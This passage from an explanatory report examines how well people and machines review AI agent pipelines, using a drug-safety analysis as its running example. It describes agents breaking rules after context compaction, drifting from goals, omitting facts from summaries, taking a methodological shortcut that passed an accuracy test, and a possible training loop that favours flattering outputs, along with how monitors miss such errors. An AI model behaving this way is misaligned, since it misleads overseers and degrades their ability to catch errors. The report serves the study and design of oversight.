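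Between rounds, the share of silent defects that participants fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They checked about as often, but their tests were better targeted and they more often understood the results. One participant said that learning about a failure made them suspect "a trap in the questions". That suspicion is useful in an experiment full of planted defects, but it would be hard to keep up over forty Mondays of good output.

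The extra care people take after a visible failure may fade after a single correct result. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, and some tasks were much harder than others, with success rates from 8% to 75%. Dissanayake and colleagues still found a gap after adjusting for the differences between tasks, but they call the result suggestive.

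### What catch rate should a team expect at a checkpoint?

The studies give very different figures:

| Study | What people reviewed | How common errors were | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues, later session | Mammograms | Half of cases | 88% |
| Evans and colleagues, in the clinic | The same mammograms | Rare | 70% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Answers from a web-browsing agent | Half of answers | 54% |
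| Dissanayake and colleagues | Short Python functions | A silent defect in one task in three | 39% |
| Anthropic | Single commands | One planted command per session | 14% |

The tasks in the table differ too much to show a trend. Only the two mammogram rows compare the same material with common and rare errors. But the catch rates in all three tests with AI agents were well below the 80% in the earlier examples for the Monday analysis. At 80%, one or two wrong reports went out each year. At 39%, nearly five would go out, and at 14%, nearly seven.

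A recorded approval is therefore weak evidence that a stage is sound, and the reviewer's confidence adds little. It seems to matter more whether the reviewer tested something specific. At the comparison checkpoint, "Does this list look reasonable?" invites the kind of general check that failed 23 times in the Python study. "Which of these drugs are known to harm the liver?" is a question with an answer that could stop the run. (A later section covers remedies and the evidence for them.)

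The checkpoint design avoids some of the conditions in these experiments. Three 15-minute reviews are much shorter than a radar watch, and the pharmacologist makes one decision a week instead of clicking through 50 prompts. They also know the subject and have a real interest in the result. But the errors are rarer than in any of the AI tests. No warning appears when the agent picks a bad list, and checking the choice may take more work than running a two-line example.

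Apparently nobody has measured how these differences balance out. None of the experiments with AI agents followed the same reviewers for months on a pipeline that was usually right, so they don't show how much catch rates fall over that time. There is also no data on how often reviewers catch faults such as an unfair comparison group or a bad rule for handling duplicates, or on how quickly analysts lose the skill to spot them.

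A team can't measure a reviewer's catch rate by waiting for natural errors either. Estimating the rate to within 20 percentage points would require about 24 bad lists, which would take 24 years at one a year. The team would also have to know about every bad list the reviewer missed.

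## How does a pipeline's behaviour change over time?

A reviewer who has approved forty good lists of comparison drugs has learned something about the pipeline that produced them, but some of that experience no longer applies if the pipeline has since changed.

A pipeline can drift for at least five reasons:

| What changes | How it could happen in the Monday analysis | Does fixing the model version prevent it? |
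|---|---|---|
| The incoming data | A regulator warns about one of the comparison drugs, and doctors report more liver injuries for it | No |
| The model | The supplier brings in a new version, which chooses comparison drugs differently | Yes, until the supplier retires the old version |
| The agent's view of a long run | The database grows, so the software starts summarising the run before step 5, and the summary leaves out an instruction | No |
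| Stored notes | A note that two reports "may" describe one patient turns into a note that they do | No |
| The prompt | After several small edits for brevity, the report no longer includes the confidence interval | No |

The first kind of drift can happen without any mistake by the agent, and it would affect an ordinary script too. Suppose the regulator's warning brings in 200 extra reports of liver injury for the comparison drugs. Liver injury then rises from 1% to about 2% of those drugs' reports, and the medicine's ratio falls from 3 to about 1.5. The medicine is as dangerous as before and every step has worked correctly, but the team no longer investigates.

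### Instructions lost in summaries

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long run the software around the agent replaces older text with a short summary. Engineers call this compaction. The summary focuses on the current task, so it may leave out a rule given hours earlier.

Suppose the team's opening message tells the agent not to compare the medicine with drugs known to harm the liver. In January the whole run fits in the context and the agent follows the rule. By June nobody has edited anything, but there are more reports, so compaction happens before step 5 and the rule is gone when the agent chooses the drugs.

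In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested whether seven models would keep following a rule after their context was compacted. Each agent received a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, did other work, and then got a request that would break the rule. No model broke the rule while it was still in the context. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30% of runs on average, with rates ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5. In a further test with repeated compaction, the rate reached 78% after four rounds.

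A long context can also make a model overlook a rule that is still there, so Chen tested GLM-5.1 for this. The model never broke the rule when it had the long, uncompressed context. It broke the rule 60% of the time when given a summary that left the rule out, and never when Chen put the rule back into the same summary. For this model at least, the violations were caused by the missing rule rather than the length of the context.

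Compaction did far more damage to a company's own rules than to general safety norms, such as not revealing someone's social security number, which models tend to follow without being told. The team's rule about liver drugs is a company rule.

Chen asked directly for the forbidden action and used very short summaries, so the 30% figure isn't an estimate for ordinary runs. When summaries were limited to 300 words, 88% of the rules survived and the agents broke them 7% of the time. At 15 words, 23% survived and the violation rate was 28%.

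The remedy takes little effort. Violations did not increase when the rules were in the system message, a block of instructions that many programs leave out of compaction. Copying the rule back into the context word for word after each compaction brought violations to zero in all seven models, and the agents still completed 99% of permitted actions.

Information can also disappear when one agent summarises its work for another. In two customer-checking tasks in *Governance at the Boundary* (2026), agents using one small model found an important fact in 26 runs and left it out of the summary in 22 of them. In one task the missing fact was a warning sign, so the agents failed to refer a risky customer to a person. In the other it would have cleared the customer, so they made a referral that wasn't needed.

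### New versions of the model

The best-known early evidence of drift between versions comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. Accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, because half of the numbers were prime and the June version called nearly every number composite. The June version had also stopped following the instruction to reason step by step, and the average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. The older GPT-3.5 improved over the same months, from 50% to 76%. So a prompt that worked well with one version could fail with the next, but the result doesn't mean that GPT-4 had become worse at everything.

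Recent updates have smaller effects, but an average score can hide them. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the same 900 questions, 50 times each, changing only the model's name in the request. They counted a question as reliably worse if its success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the drop was unlikely to be due to chance. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the average score on hard mathematics rose by 7.3 points, but while 17% of the questions became reliably better, 6% became reliably worse. In the six comparisons where the average rose, between 4.4% and 8.3% of questions got worse.

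Xu and Wu chose sets of questions that the models sometimes got wrong, so routine work would probably show less change. But some of the changes they found would matter a lot in a pipeline. On a test of following instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5, and almost all of the fall disappeared when the scoring ignored small differences in format. Differences that a person might not notice could change a script's output. If step 6 counts only the exact label "liver injury" and the new model writes "liver injury (possible)", those cases drop out of the ratio.

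Model updates are especially likely to break requirements that nobody wrote down. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) followed updates within two families of models and found that large declines were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. For example, a team may never have written a rule against drugs that harm the liver because the old model happened to avoid them, and the new model may not avoid them.

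A team also cannot easily predict which cases will get worse results after a model update. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested signals such as the new model's confidence, and none worked across all tasks and updates. Testing on cases with known answers is more dependable.

A supplier may also change a model without announcing it. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 online model services for more than four months. Every hour they sent each service the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities it gave for the first piece of the reply. These probabilities normally vary a little, so a large, lasting shift suggests something has changed. They found 37 suspected changes, or about one per service every 14 months. All but three involved open-weight models, which many companies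 host, and none involved the 19 OpenAI services. No provider confirmed a change, and the method can't show whether the answers got worse.

### When the supplier retires a model

A model's retirement is easier to notice, because requests to the old model usually start to fail. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) used code changes on GitHub to study how open-source projects dealt with retirements. An estimated 82% of the moves away from a retired model came after the shutdown date. Only 40% of the late changes in a hand-checked sample were repairs to working software, so the 82% figure should not be read as the share of applications that broke.

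Developers seemed more likely to move before a shutdown when they had more notice. They typically had 60 to 114 days' notice for Anthropic's models, and 89% of their moves away from those models came after the shutdown. For an OpenAI service with a year's notice, 13% of moves came after the shutdown, though that service took more work to replace, which may also have encouraged developers to plan.

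The failure was silent in 14 of 180 hand-checked changes (8%), meaning that the software caught the error message and carried on with an empty result or a stock answer. One application for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. A Monday pipeline with the same flaw might treat every failed classification as "not liver injury" and report a reassuringly low ratio.

### Notes that agents keep between runs

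Many agents save notes for later use. This can spare the drug-safety team from explaining the same abbreviation every week, but mistakes in the notes can also carry over from one week to the next.

One danger is that a note becomes more certain each time the agent rewrites it. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) gives an example in which a person's plan to start an academy became a statement that she was already building it. When Gemma, a Google model, did the rewriting, one error rate rose from 8.4% to 69.7% by the fourth round, and another rose from 15.8% to 78.1%. In the Monday analysis, "the pharmacologist accepted this drug for one week" could turn into "the pharmacologist approved this drug".

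Errors can also persist when a system leaves its notes unchanged. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) found that the effect of an error faded in a memory that the system continually updated, but persisted in one that kept each entry separate. Rewriting can evidently remove old errors as well as create new ones, and the balance depends on how the system does it. Notes that were accurate when written can also go out of date. In *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026), a check of 25 bad recommendations traced 16 to outdated information that the agent should have dropped.

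*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes how an agent can copy a mistake from a saved example into new work, then save that work as another example. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) calls this "error reproduction" because the original error ends up in a newly written note.

Errors in an agent's memory do less harm when the agent can still see the original evidence. *MemDoctor* (2026) placed false values in an agent's memory and found 80% of them still there at the end of the dialogue. The false values raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when the agent had no other evidence, but by only 10 when other records or images still supported the right answer. An agent that rereads the raw reports each week therefore has a better chance of noticing that an old note about them is wrong.

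### Small edits to the prompt

People also change prompts for good reasons, such as making a report shorter or its tone less alarming. The danger is that each edit seems too minor to test. Hardly anyone would notice an edit that lowered the share of correct outputs by half a percentage point, but ten such edits would lower the share from 95% to 90%.

There is less direct evidence for this gradual build-up than for the other causes, but single edits can have mixed effects. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, describe how the software company Verint replaced the model in a system that answers customer-service questions. When they had an automatic tool rewrite the prompt to suit a new model, accuracy appeared to rise by 2.5 points on the company's own questions, which could easily have been chance, and fell by 3.3 points on a public set. A team that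 tested only on its own questions might have kept the rewrite. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) adds that small changes in wording can alter an output's format and break the next step.

### Does an agent keep drifting, or does it settle?

Most of these changes come from outside the model or from the software around it. Researchers have also asked whether an agent gradually abandons its goal during a long run, which is a separate problem from errors accumulating as the number of steps grows.

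Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. Each had a goal, such as maximising profit, while emails and news articles pushed it towards a conflicting one, such as cutting emissions. All four drifted from their original goal to some extent. The best, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added software, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words). Stating the goal more forcefully reduced the drift in every model.

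Newer models did much better in the same simulation. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found essentially no drift over 30 steps in any model except the older GPT-4o mini. They then let the newer models take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, and several continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 resisted drift consistently across their tests. So switching to a better model halfway through a bad run, and giving it the full history, may not solve the problem.

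Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that drift levels off. They measured how far the word choices of three small or medium-sized models differed from those of GPT-4.1 as a conversation went on. They attribute the levelling off to a balance between the difference each turn adds and the model's correction of existing difference. If each turn adds 4 units and the model corrects 20% of the existing difference, the total settles at 20, because 20% of 20 is 4. Reminding the models of the goal lowered the level at which drift settled, from an estimated 20.4 to 17.6 for the smallest Llama model.

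The conversations lasted about eight to ten turns, too short to tell a stable level from slow growth. The measure is also distance from another model, so an agent could stay at a steady distance from that model and still be wrong every week. The finding is compatible with Chen's 78% because Dongre and colleagues' models could still read the original instructions, while in Chen's experiment compaction had often deleted them.

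*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) simulated 847 workflows and reports that drift cut task success by 42%, from 87.3% to 50.6%. It scored the workflows' stability on an index that combines 12 measures, such as output length and the order in which agents use tools. The 42% is how much lower the success rate was in workflows that scored below 0.70 than in those that scored above 0.85.

This doesn't show that real agents lose 42% of their success over time. The workflows' behaviour came from Rath's assumptions, and the comparison leaves out the workflows in the middle. The comparison is also partly circular, because drifting workflows needed three times as many human interventions, but the intervention rate is one of the 12 measures used to classify them as drifting. The simulation can show what would follow if agents behaved as Rath assumes, and the index is a useful list of things to log. Testing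 the assumptions would require records from real pipelines over many months.

### Detecting drift with a reference set

At one report a week, the team would need almost three years to collect 150, and it would also have to know which were right. The team can avoid the wait by regularly rerunning a reference set, which is a collection of fixed inputs with known correct outputs. For step 4, the set might contain descriptions of side effects that two experts have classified. For step 3, it might contain groups of reports that somebody has already sorted by patient.

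Because the inputs stay the same, a lower score means that something in the pipeline has changed. The test cases should go through the same prompts, stored notes and summaries as the real data, and the agent shouldn't have access to the answers. If the team instead tests step 5 in a fresh, short session, the agent will still have the rule about liver drugs in its context, and the test will miss the effect of compaction.

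The number of cases depends on the size of the fall that the team wants to detect. Suppose the pipeline normally gets 95% of cases right and the team wants to know if this drops to 90%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real fall. The number of cases is approximately:

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₀ − p₁)]²

p₀ is the normal success rate and p₁ is the lower one. 1.645 and 0.842 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With p₀ = 0.95 and p₁ = 0.90, the numerator is 0.359 + 0.253 ≈ 0.611. Dividing by 0.05 and squaring gives about 150 cases.

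| Fall from 95% correct to | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| 85% | about 45 |
| 90% | about 150 |
| 93% | about 820 |

With 150 cases, the team would expect seven or eight errors in a normal test. An alarm at 13 errors would give a false alarm 4% of the time and detect a fall in accuracy to 90% about 75% of the time. An alarm at 12 raises these figures to 7% and 83%. The team can't get exactly 5% and 80%, because errors come in whole numbers. If the team tests weekly with the alarm at 13, it should expect about two false alarms a year.

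The limit must stay fixed. If the team compares each month only with the month before, it will never see more than half a point of change from the prompt edits, even after ten edits have added up to a five-point drop.

The calculation also assumes that the team can tell right answers from wrong ones, which is much harder with a machine grader. On Verint's own questions, Casey and colleagues' best automatic grader accepted about 90% of the correct answers but also about 38% of the wrong ones. With that grader, a real fall from 95% to 90% would look like a fall from about 88% to 85%, and the team would need roughly 1,000 cases to detect it. The 38% is uncertain because it comes from a small sample. To correct for the grader's errors, Casey and colleagues have people grade some of the answers and use the results to adjust the automatic scores. For classifications, a script can compare the agent's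 label with the right one.

Running each case once is enough to detect an overall decline but is a poor way to find which cases got worse. When Xu and Wu picked one answer per question from each version at random, a newly wrong answer appeared for only 87 of the 202 questions that had become reliably worse. The other half of the newly wrong answers came from questions that had not become reliably worse. The team can rerun any newly failing case ten times and treat it as worse if it passes seven times or fewer. This would catch about 95% of the rerun cases whose success rate had fallen to 50% and wrongly flag about 1% of those still at 95%.

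### Watching the incoming data and the traffic

A reference set can't detect a change in the incoming data, because its own inputs never change. For that, the team needs to compare each week's reports with those from a normal period. One common measure is the population stability index, which adds up the following for every category:

(new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

If reports from one country jump from 5% to 40% of the total, the index is about 0.89. Analysts often treat anything above 0.25 as a large shift. But when the regulator's warning doubles the share of liver reports in the comparison group from 1% to 2%, the index is only about 0.007, even though the medicine's ratio has halved. The team should also plot the numbers that go directly into the ratio, including the share of liver reports in the comparison group.

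Other methods look for drift in the messages that pass between a pipeline's parts. Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026), in *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*, measure how much each message helps to predict the next, without needing known correct answers. They haven't yet tested whether this gives a useful warning of drift, and they say it doesn't show whether an answer is correct. They also point out that checking outputs may miss an upstream problem if the output still looks plausible, and that checking against written rules misses any change the rules don't cover.

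### Why fewer corrections may be bad news

The team can also track how often reviewers change the pipeline's output, which Rath calls "the ultimate drift indicator". This takes almost no extra work if the artifact trail already records reviewers' decisions. A sudden rise in corrections is worth investigating, but a fall is much harder to interpret.

Leaving aside needless changes, the correction rate is the share of runs that contain an error multiplied by the share of those errors that the reviewer catches. Suppose reviewers corrected 12% of runs last year and 6% this year. All three of this year's explanations in the table fit the 6%:

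| | Runs with an error | Errors caught | Runs corrected | Reports sent out wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 15% | 80% | 12% | 3% |
| This year, if the work improved | 7.5% | 80% | 6% | 1.5% |
| This year, if review became less careful | 15% | 40% | 6% | 9% |
| This year, if both got worse | 30% | 20% | 6% | 24% |

In the last row, the pipeline makes twice as many errors as before and eight times as many wrong reports go out, but a manager who looks only at corrections would think it had improved. Automation complacency makes this a realistic danger.

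For a weekly pipeline, the fall might also be due to chance. A correction rate of 12% is about six corrections a year. Even if neither the work nor the reviewing had changed, the team would see three or fewer corrections in about 12% of years.

The reference set helps to separate these explanations because its score doesn't depend on the reviewer. If the score is steady while corrections fall, the team should suspect a change in the reviewing or an easier mix of incoming cases. The team can measure the catch rate with seeded errors, which the next section covers. Recording the reason for each correction also helps, since the number may have fallen only because a reviewer stopped fixing commas.

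### What to do about drift

The first precaution is to request a dated version of the model instead of "latest". The team can then choose when to adopt announced updates, until the supplier retires that version. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models and OpenAI at least six months for generally available ones, according to Kim, though a preview model may get only two weeks. Sixty days gives the drug-safety team about eight Mondays to run the old and new models side by side. A team that needs the same model for longer can run an open-weight one on its own computers.

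Before switching, the team should test the new model on the reference set and look at individual failures as well as the average. Few developers seem to do this, as only 4.5% of the code changes in Kim's study mentioned a set of tests. The results can be decisive. Casey and colleagues rejected two candidate models early because they couldn't reliably produce the required format. In *Prompt Migration* (2025), prompts that passed every test on an older GPT-4 model passed 98% on GPT-4.1, and the 2% that failed were enough to stop the company's automatic release process.

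The simplest defence against drift from old conversations and notes is to start each Monday's run with a clean context. The agent reads the approved plan and rules from a file and doesn't see last week's conversation. It loses some useful experience, so the team can keep a short file of notes that a person has checked. If a run has already gone wrong, a fresh start is safer than asking another model to continue from the same history.

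When a change causes harm, the team can roll back to the last version that passed. It has to restore the prompt, scripts and stored notes along with the model, because an old model will still follow a bad note. But *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) found that going back to an older model can make more cases worse than the upgrade did. In Xu and Wu's mathematics results, for example, returning from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.4 would recover the 6% of questions that had become worse but lose the improvement on 17%. If only a few kinds of case have become worse, the team may do better to keep the new model and fix the prompt, or to send those cases to a person.

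The team then has to recheck every report since the reference set last passed. With a monthly test, that means four or five reports.

None of this helps if the data has changed. After the regulator's warning, the old model would calculate the same ratio of 1.5 as the new one. A pharmacologist has to decide whether the drug still belongs in the comparison group.

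## What keeps review effective, and when should a machine do it?

The easiest way to keep reviewers careful is to remind them to check. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that tested this. In it, 144 students flew a simulated aircraft, 48 alone and the rest in crews of two. An automated aid told them when something needed a response. They knew that the aid sometimes made mistakes and that their instruments never did. In each session, the aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

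On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction made no difference, and telling people in training that they must verify had no reliable effect either. People whose training explained automation bias followed 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after normal training, but they missed as many unannounced events as everyone else.

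### A second reviewer

The crews did no better than the people working alone. If two people had checked independently, and either could have stopped a mistake, a crew would have followed about 1.8 wrong instructions instead of 3.25. But both crew members watched the same screen and read the same messages, and the co-pilot also had multiplication problems to do. With 48 crews and 48 individuals, the experiment could have missed a small benefit.

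A second reviewer probably helps more if they see different material from the first, or decide before hearing the first reviewer's opinion. Two pharmacologists who discuss the agent's list together would be similar to Skitka's crews, and would cost twice as much as one pharmacologist.

Holding reviewers accountable may not be enough either. When Mosier, Skitka and Heers imposed accountability on airline pilots in a simulator, it had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check more and make fewer errors, but that may be because conscientious pilots both feel more accountable and work more carefully.

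### Fewer decisions, with more information

A person who faces 200 permission prompts in a night can't study each one. A reviewer with only three decisions to make has time to consider much more information about each.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured how much this information helps. They had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests from an agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one example, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals, and the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows that the agent built the file from raw invoice rows.

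| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

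Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The benefit of organising those facts is less certain, since the 95% interval runs from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. When a violation depended on several linked steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either of the last two displays.

At 33 seconds each, 200 prompts would take almost two hours, so giving reviewers this much information is practical only if they have few decisions to make. But everyone in the study made 12 decisions, so the study didn't test whether people decide better when they have fewer to make.

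### Asking for the reviewer's answer first

A pharmacologist who opens the agent's list first tends to ask whether it looks reasonable, while one who has already written down which drugs belong on it, and which don't, can compare the two lists. Writing down the expected answers first is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept a recommendation.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of delaying an AI's suggestions in an online study of 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong. Some people saw its suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Others had to answer first, click to request the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

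| | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | 64% | 48% | n/a |
| Right ingredient over all questions | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Cognitive forcing helped when the AI was wrong, though people using it still did much worse than people who saw no AI suggestion. Overall, it made almost no difference. Judging from the averages, people with cognitive forcing did slightly worse when the AI was right (about 67% against 72%), but that gap may be due to chance. The three forms worked about equally well, so the study doesn't show that answering first is better than waiting. When the AI was wrong, people also tended to do best with the designs they liked least, so a team that chooses its review screen by popularity may get one that catches fewer of the AI's mistakes.

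For the Monday analysis, the pharmacologist might need five minutes to write a list first, and a script could then highlight the differences. If one list a year is bad, most differences will be harmless, so each one should prompt a question rather than an automatic rejection.

### Seeded errors

Airport X-ray screeners also search for things that almost never appear. Many airports use threat image projection, software that inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. If the screener misses it, the software alerts them. This makes targets more common, gives screeners feedback they would otherwise rarely get, and records how many they catch.

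The records can show when performance falls. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss security research centre, mentions a study of such data in which detection fell after ten minutes when workload was high. According to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, the EU lets screeners work for only 20 minutes at a time, although little is known about how their performance changes during that period. The drug-safety team's 15-minute checkpoints would fit within the EU limit.

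This is evidence that seeding can measure performance. It is harder to test whether seeding also helps screeners catch real weapons, because nobody can count the ones they miss.

Measuring one person's performance takes a lot of data. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling results and using a large library of items that represent what screeners need to find. A team that always plants the same misspelled drug name will learn only how well its reviewers spot that misspelling.

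The case checkpoint is the easiest place to start, because each week's material contains many groups of reports. If the team planted two groups of duplicates a week, it would have 24 after 12 weeks, enough to estimate the catch rate to within about 20 percentage points. There is only one comparison list a week, so planting a bad list every fourth Monday would take almost two years to reach 24, and the pharmacologist would also have to review the real list on those days. But the planted lists would raise the share of bad lists from about 2% to about 22%, so bad lists would no longer be rare.

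The catch rate also gives an estimate of how many real errors got through:

real errors ≈ real errors found ÷ share of planted errors caught

If reviewers catch 60% of the planted duplicates and find 12 real ones in a year, there were probably about 20, and 8 reached the analysis. This estimate holds only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones.

A planted error could also end up in a real report, so the pipeline should plant errors only in a copy of the data, and the release script should refuse any file that contains one. The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, recommends planted errors but warns that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance, and that managers could reuse the data to judge performance. If managers do this, reviewers will learn to look for the planted errors instead of the real ones.

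### Returning some work to people

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that people regularly do the task without AI, and that they alternate between assisted and unassisted work. They cite a 1996 flight-simulator study by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, in which people who took back an automated monitoring task for ten minutes caught more of the automation's failures afterwards. The effect was seen within a single experiment, so it doesn't show whether occasional manual analysis would maintain a pharmacologist's skills for years.

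If the Monday analysis takes a skilled analyst half a day, doing it by hand once a quarter would take two days a year. Where the manual and automated versions differ, the team shouldn't assume the person is right, because researchers in the medical reviews described earlier missed more eligible studies than the software did. Once the team has settled the differences, it can add those cases to its reference set.

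### Random audits

In a random audit, someone rechecks a few randomly chosen finished outputs after the normal review. The sample size limits what the audit can establish. If a share p of outputs is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in n randomly chosen outputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1% and n = 300, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if 300 outputs contain no errors, the team can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. When an audit finds no errors, dividing 3 by the number of outputs checked gives approximately this limit. If the auditor finds one error in 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%, and with two, to about 2.1%.

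This assumes that the auditor recognises every error. An auditor who catches only half of them can only show that the error rate is below 2%, rather than below 1%. An audit therefore needs to be more thorough than the original review, for example by starting from the raw reports instead of the agent's summary.

It would take the team almost six years to produce 300 weekly reports. Step 4's classifications are better to audit, because checking 25 a week would reach 300 in 12 weeks. But an overall error rate can hide a serious problem. If 1% of the database's 1,000 reports about the medicine are misclassified, all 10 errors could be among the 30 reports about liver injury. The auditor should read all 30 liver injury reports and sample the rest.

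An audit should also examine the method. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a primer from the research institute Data & Society, describes a biology lab that was testing AI agents. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the flies, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. By luck, that fly was close to average, so the answer passed the lab's accuracy test. The researchers found the mistake only because they checked how the agent had worked.

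Such checks can take a long time. Passi and Singh mention a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages to answer a simple geography question about presidents' birthplaces. The log was 7,230 words long.

### Does the design of agents weaken oversight?

All these remedies leave the agent's design unchanged, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that the design is part of the problem. Agents produce plans, logs and approval requests faster than people can absorb them, and the same person has to use the agent, approve its actions and understand the subject. They argue that doing this for long periods weakens the attention and skill the job requires.

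The paper also describes a feedback loop that could arise without anyone intending it. Suppose a developer treats approvals as a sign of good work and uses them to train the next version. Tired reviewers approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, so training produces more such summaries, and later reviewers see even less reason to look closely. The paper cites evidence for parts of the loop, such as people preferring models that flatter them, but doesn't identify a deployed agent that has gone through the whole cycle.

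The paper also suggests asking reviewers what evidence would change their minds, watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, and dropping targets that reward people for approving more work. It says that people who benefit when the work is approved shouldn't review it.

The authors answer three objections:

- **People will adapt, as they did to search engines.** Mitchell and colleagues reply that search users judge results, while agent users authorise actions, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Much of their evidence that the harm is already happening comes from self-reports and early studies, so this reply is fairly weak.
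- **Better tools will solve the problem.** They reply that explanations can increase misplaced trust, and that no interface can fix an excessive workload. This is better supported. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study, the improved display made people more confident without helping them catch more errors.
- **Better-aligned AI won't need oversight.** They reply that nobody has demonstrated this, and that approvals from tired reviewers are a poor basis for training it.

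Passi and Singh's primer reaches similar conclusions, but it isn't independent support because Samir Passi co-wrote both. It says effective oversight requires knowledge of what the agent can do, a view of what it is doing, control over it, and time to intervene. Companies often supply the last two as approval prompts and pause buttons, but a pause button helps little if the user can't tell when to press it.

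The primer suggests showing people a few signs that would reveal a broken method. In the fly lab, a researcher plotted the positions of the left and right legs, which should alternate when a fly walks. The drug-safety team could calculate the ratio for a side effect that the medicine is already known to cause. If that ratio suddenly dropped to 1, something earlier in the pipeline would probably be broken. (This wouldn't reveal a comparison group that was unsuitable only for liver injury.)

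Passi and Singh also want organisations to decide in advance who may stop an agent, demand a rerun or inspect its records, and to give those people paid time to do it. Otherwise the reviewer becomes a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent.

Experiments have tested only some of these ideas:

| Remedy | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders to verify | Skitka, flight simulation | No effect |
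| Training about automation bias | Same experiment | Fewer wrong instructions followed, no fewer missed events |
| Second person | Same experiment | No difference |
| More information at approval | Hossain and colleagues, simulated requests | Fewer unsafe approvals, more time and effort |
| Cognitive forcing | Buçinca and colleagues, meal choices | Less reliance on wrong advice, no overall gain |
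| Returning work to people | 1996 flight simulation | Better monitoring afterwards |
| Seeded errors | Routine use at airports | Measures detection, effect on real errors unclear |

Mitchell and colleagues present two of their monitoring ideas as new: checking whether reviewers ask for more evidence when the stakes rise, and checking whether an agent's writing changes as its reviewer tires. They ran no experiments, and none of the experiments in the table followed people reviewing a real pipeline for months.

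### How much can a machine reviewer catch?

Fang Zhou, who built the X-ray astronomy pipeline auto_research, tested its checks by planting 65 defects in its analysis tools. Automatic checks first ran each altered tool's tests and scanned for signs of made-up data. If the tool passed, a language model reviewed its code. This reviewer came from a different company than the model that writes the tools. Zhou also submitted 69 changes with no planted defect.

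| Kind of defect | Planted | Stopped by automatic checks | Stopped by the model | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up values | 14 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Wrong result that a test exposes | 4 | 4 | n/a | 0 |
| Wrong result that the tests miss | 15 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Tests that check nothing | 9 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Hidden limits, such as an unjustified constant | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Missing files or descriptions | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
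| Defects chosen to get past the automatic checks | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 65 | 18 | 46 | 1 |

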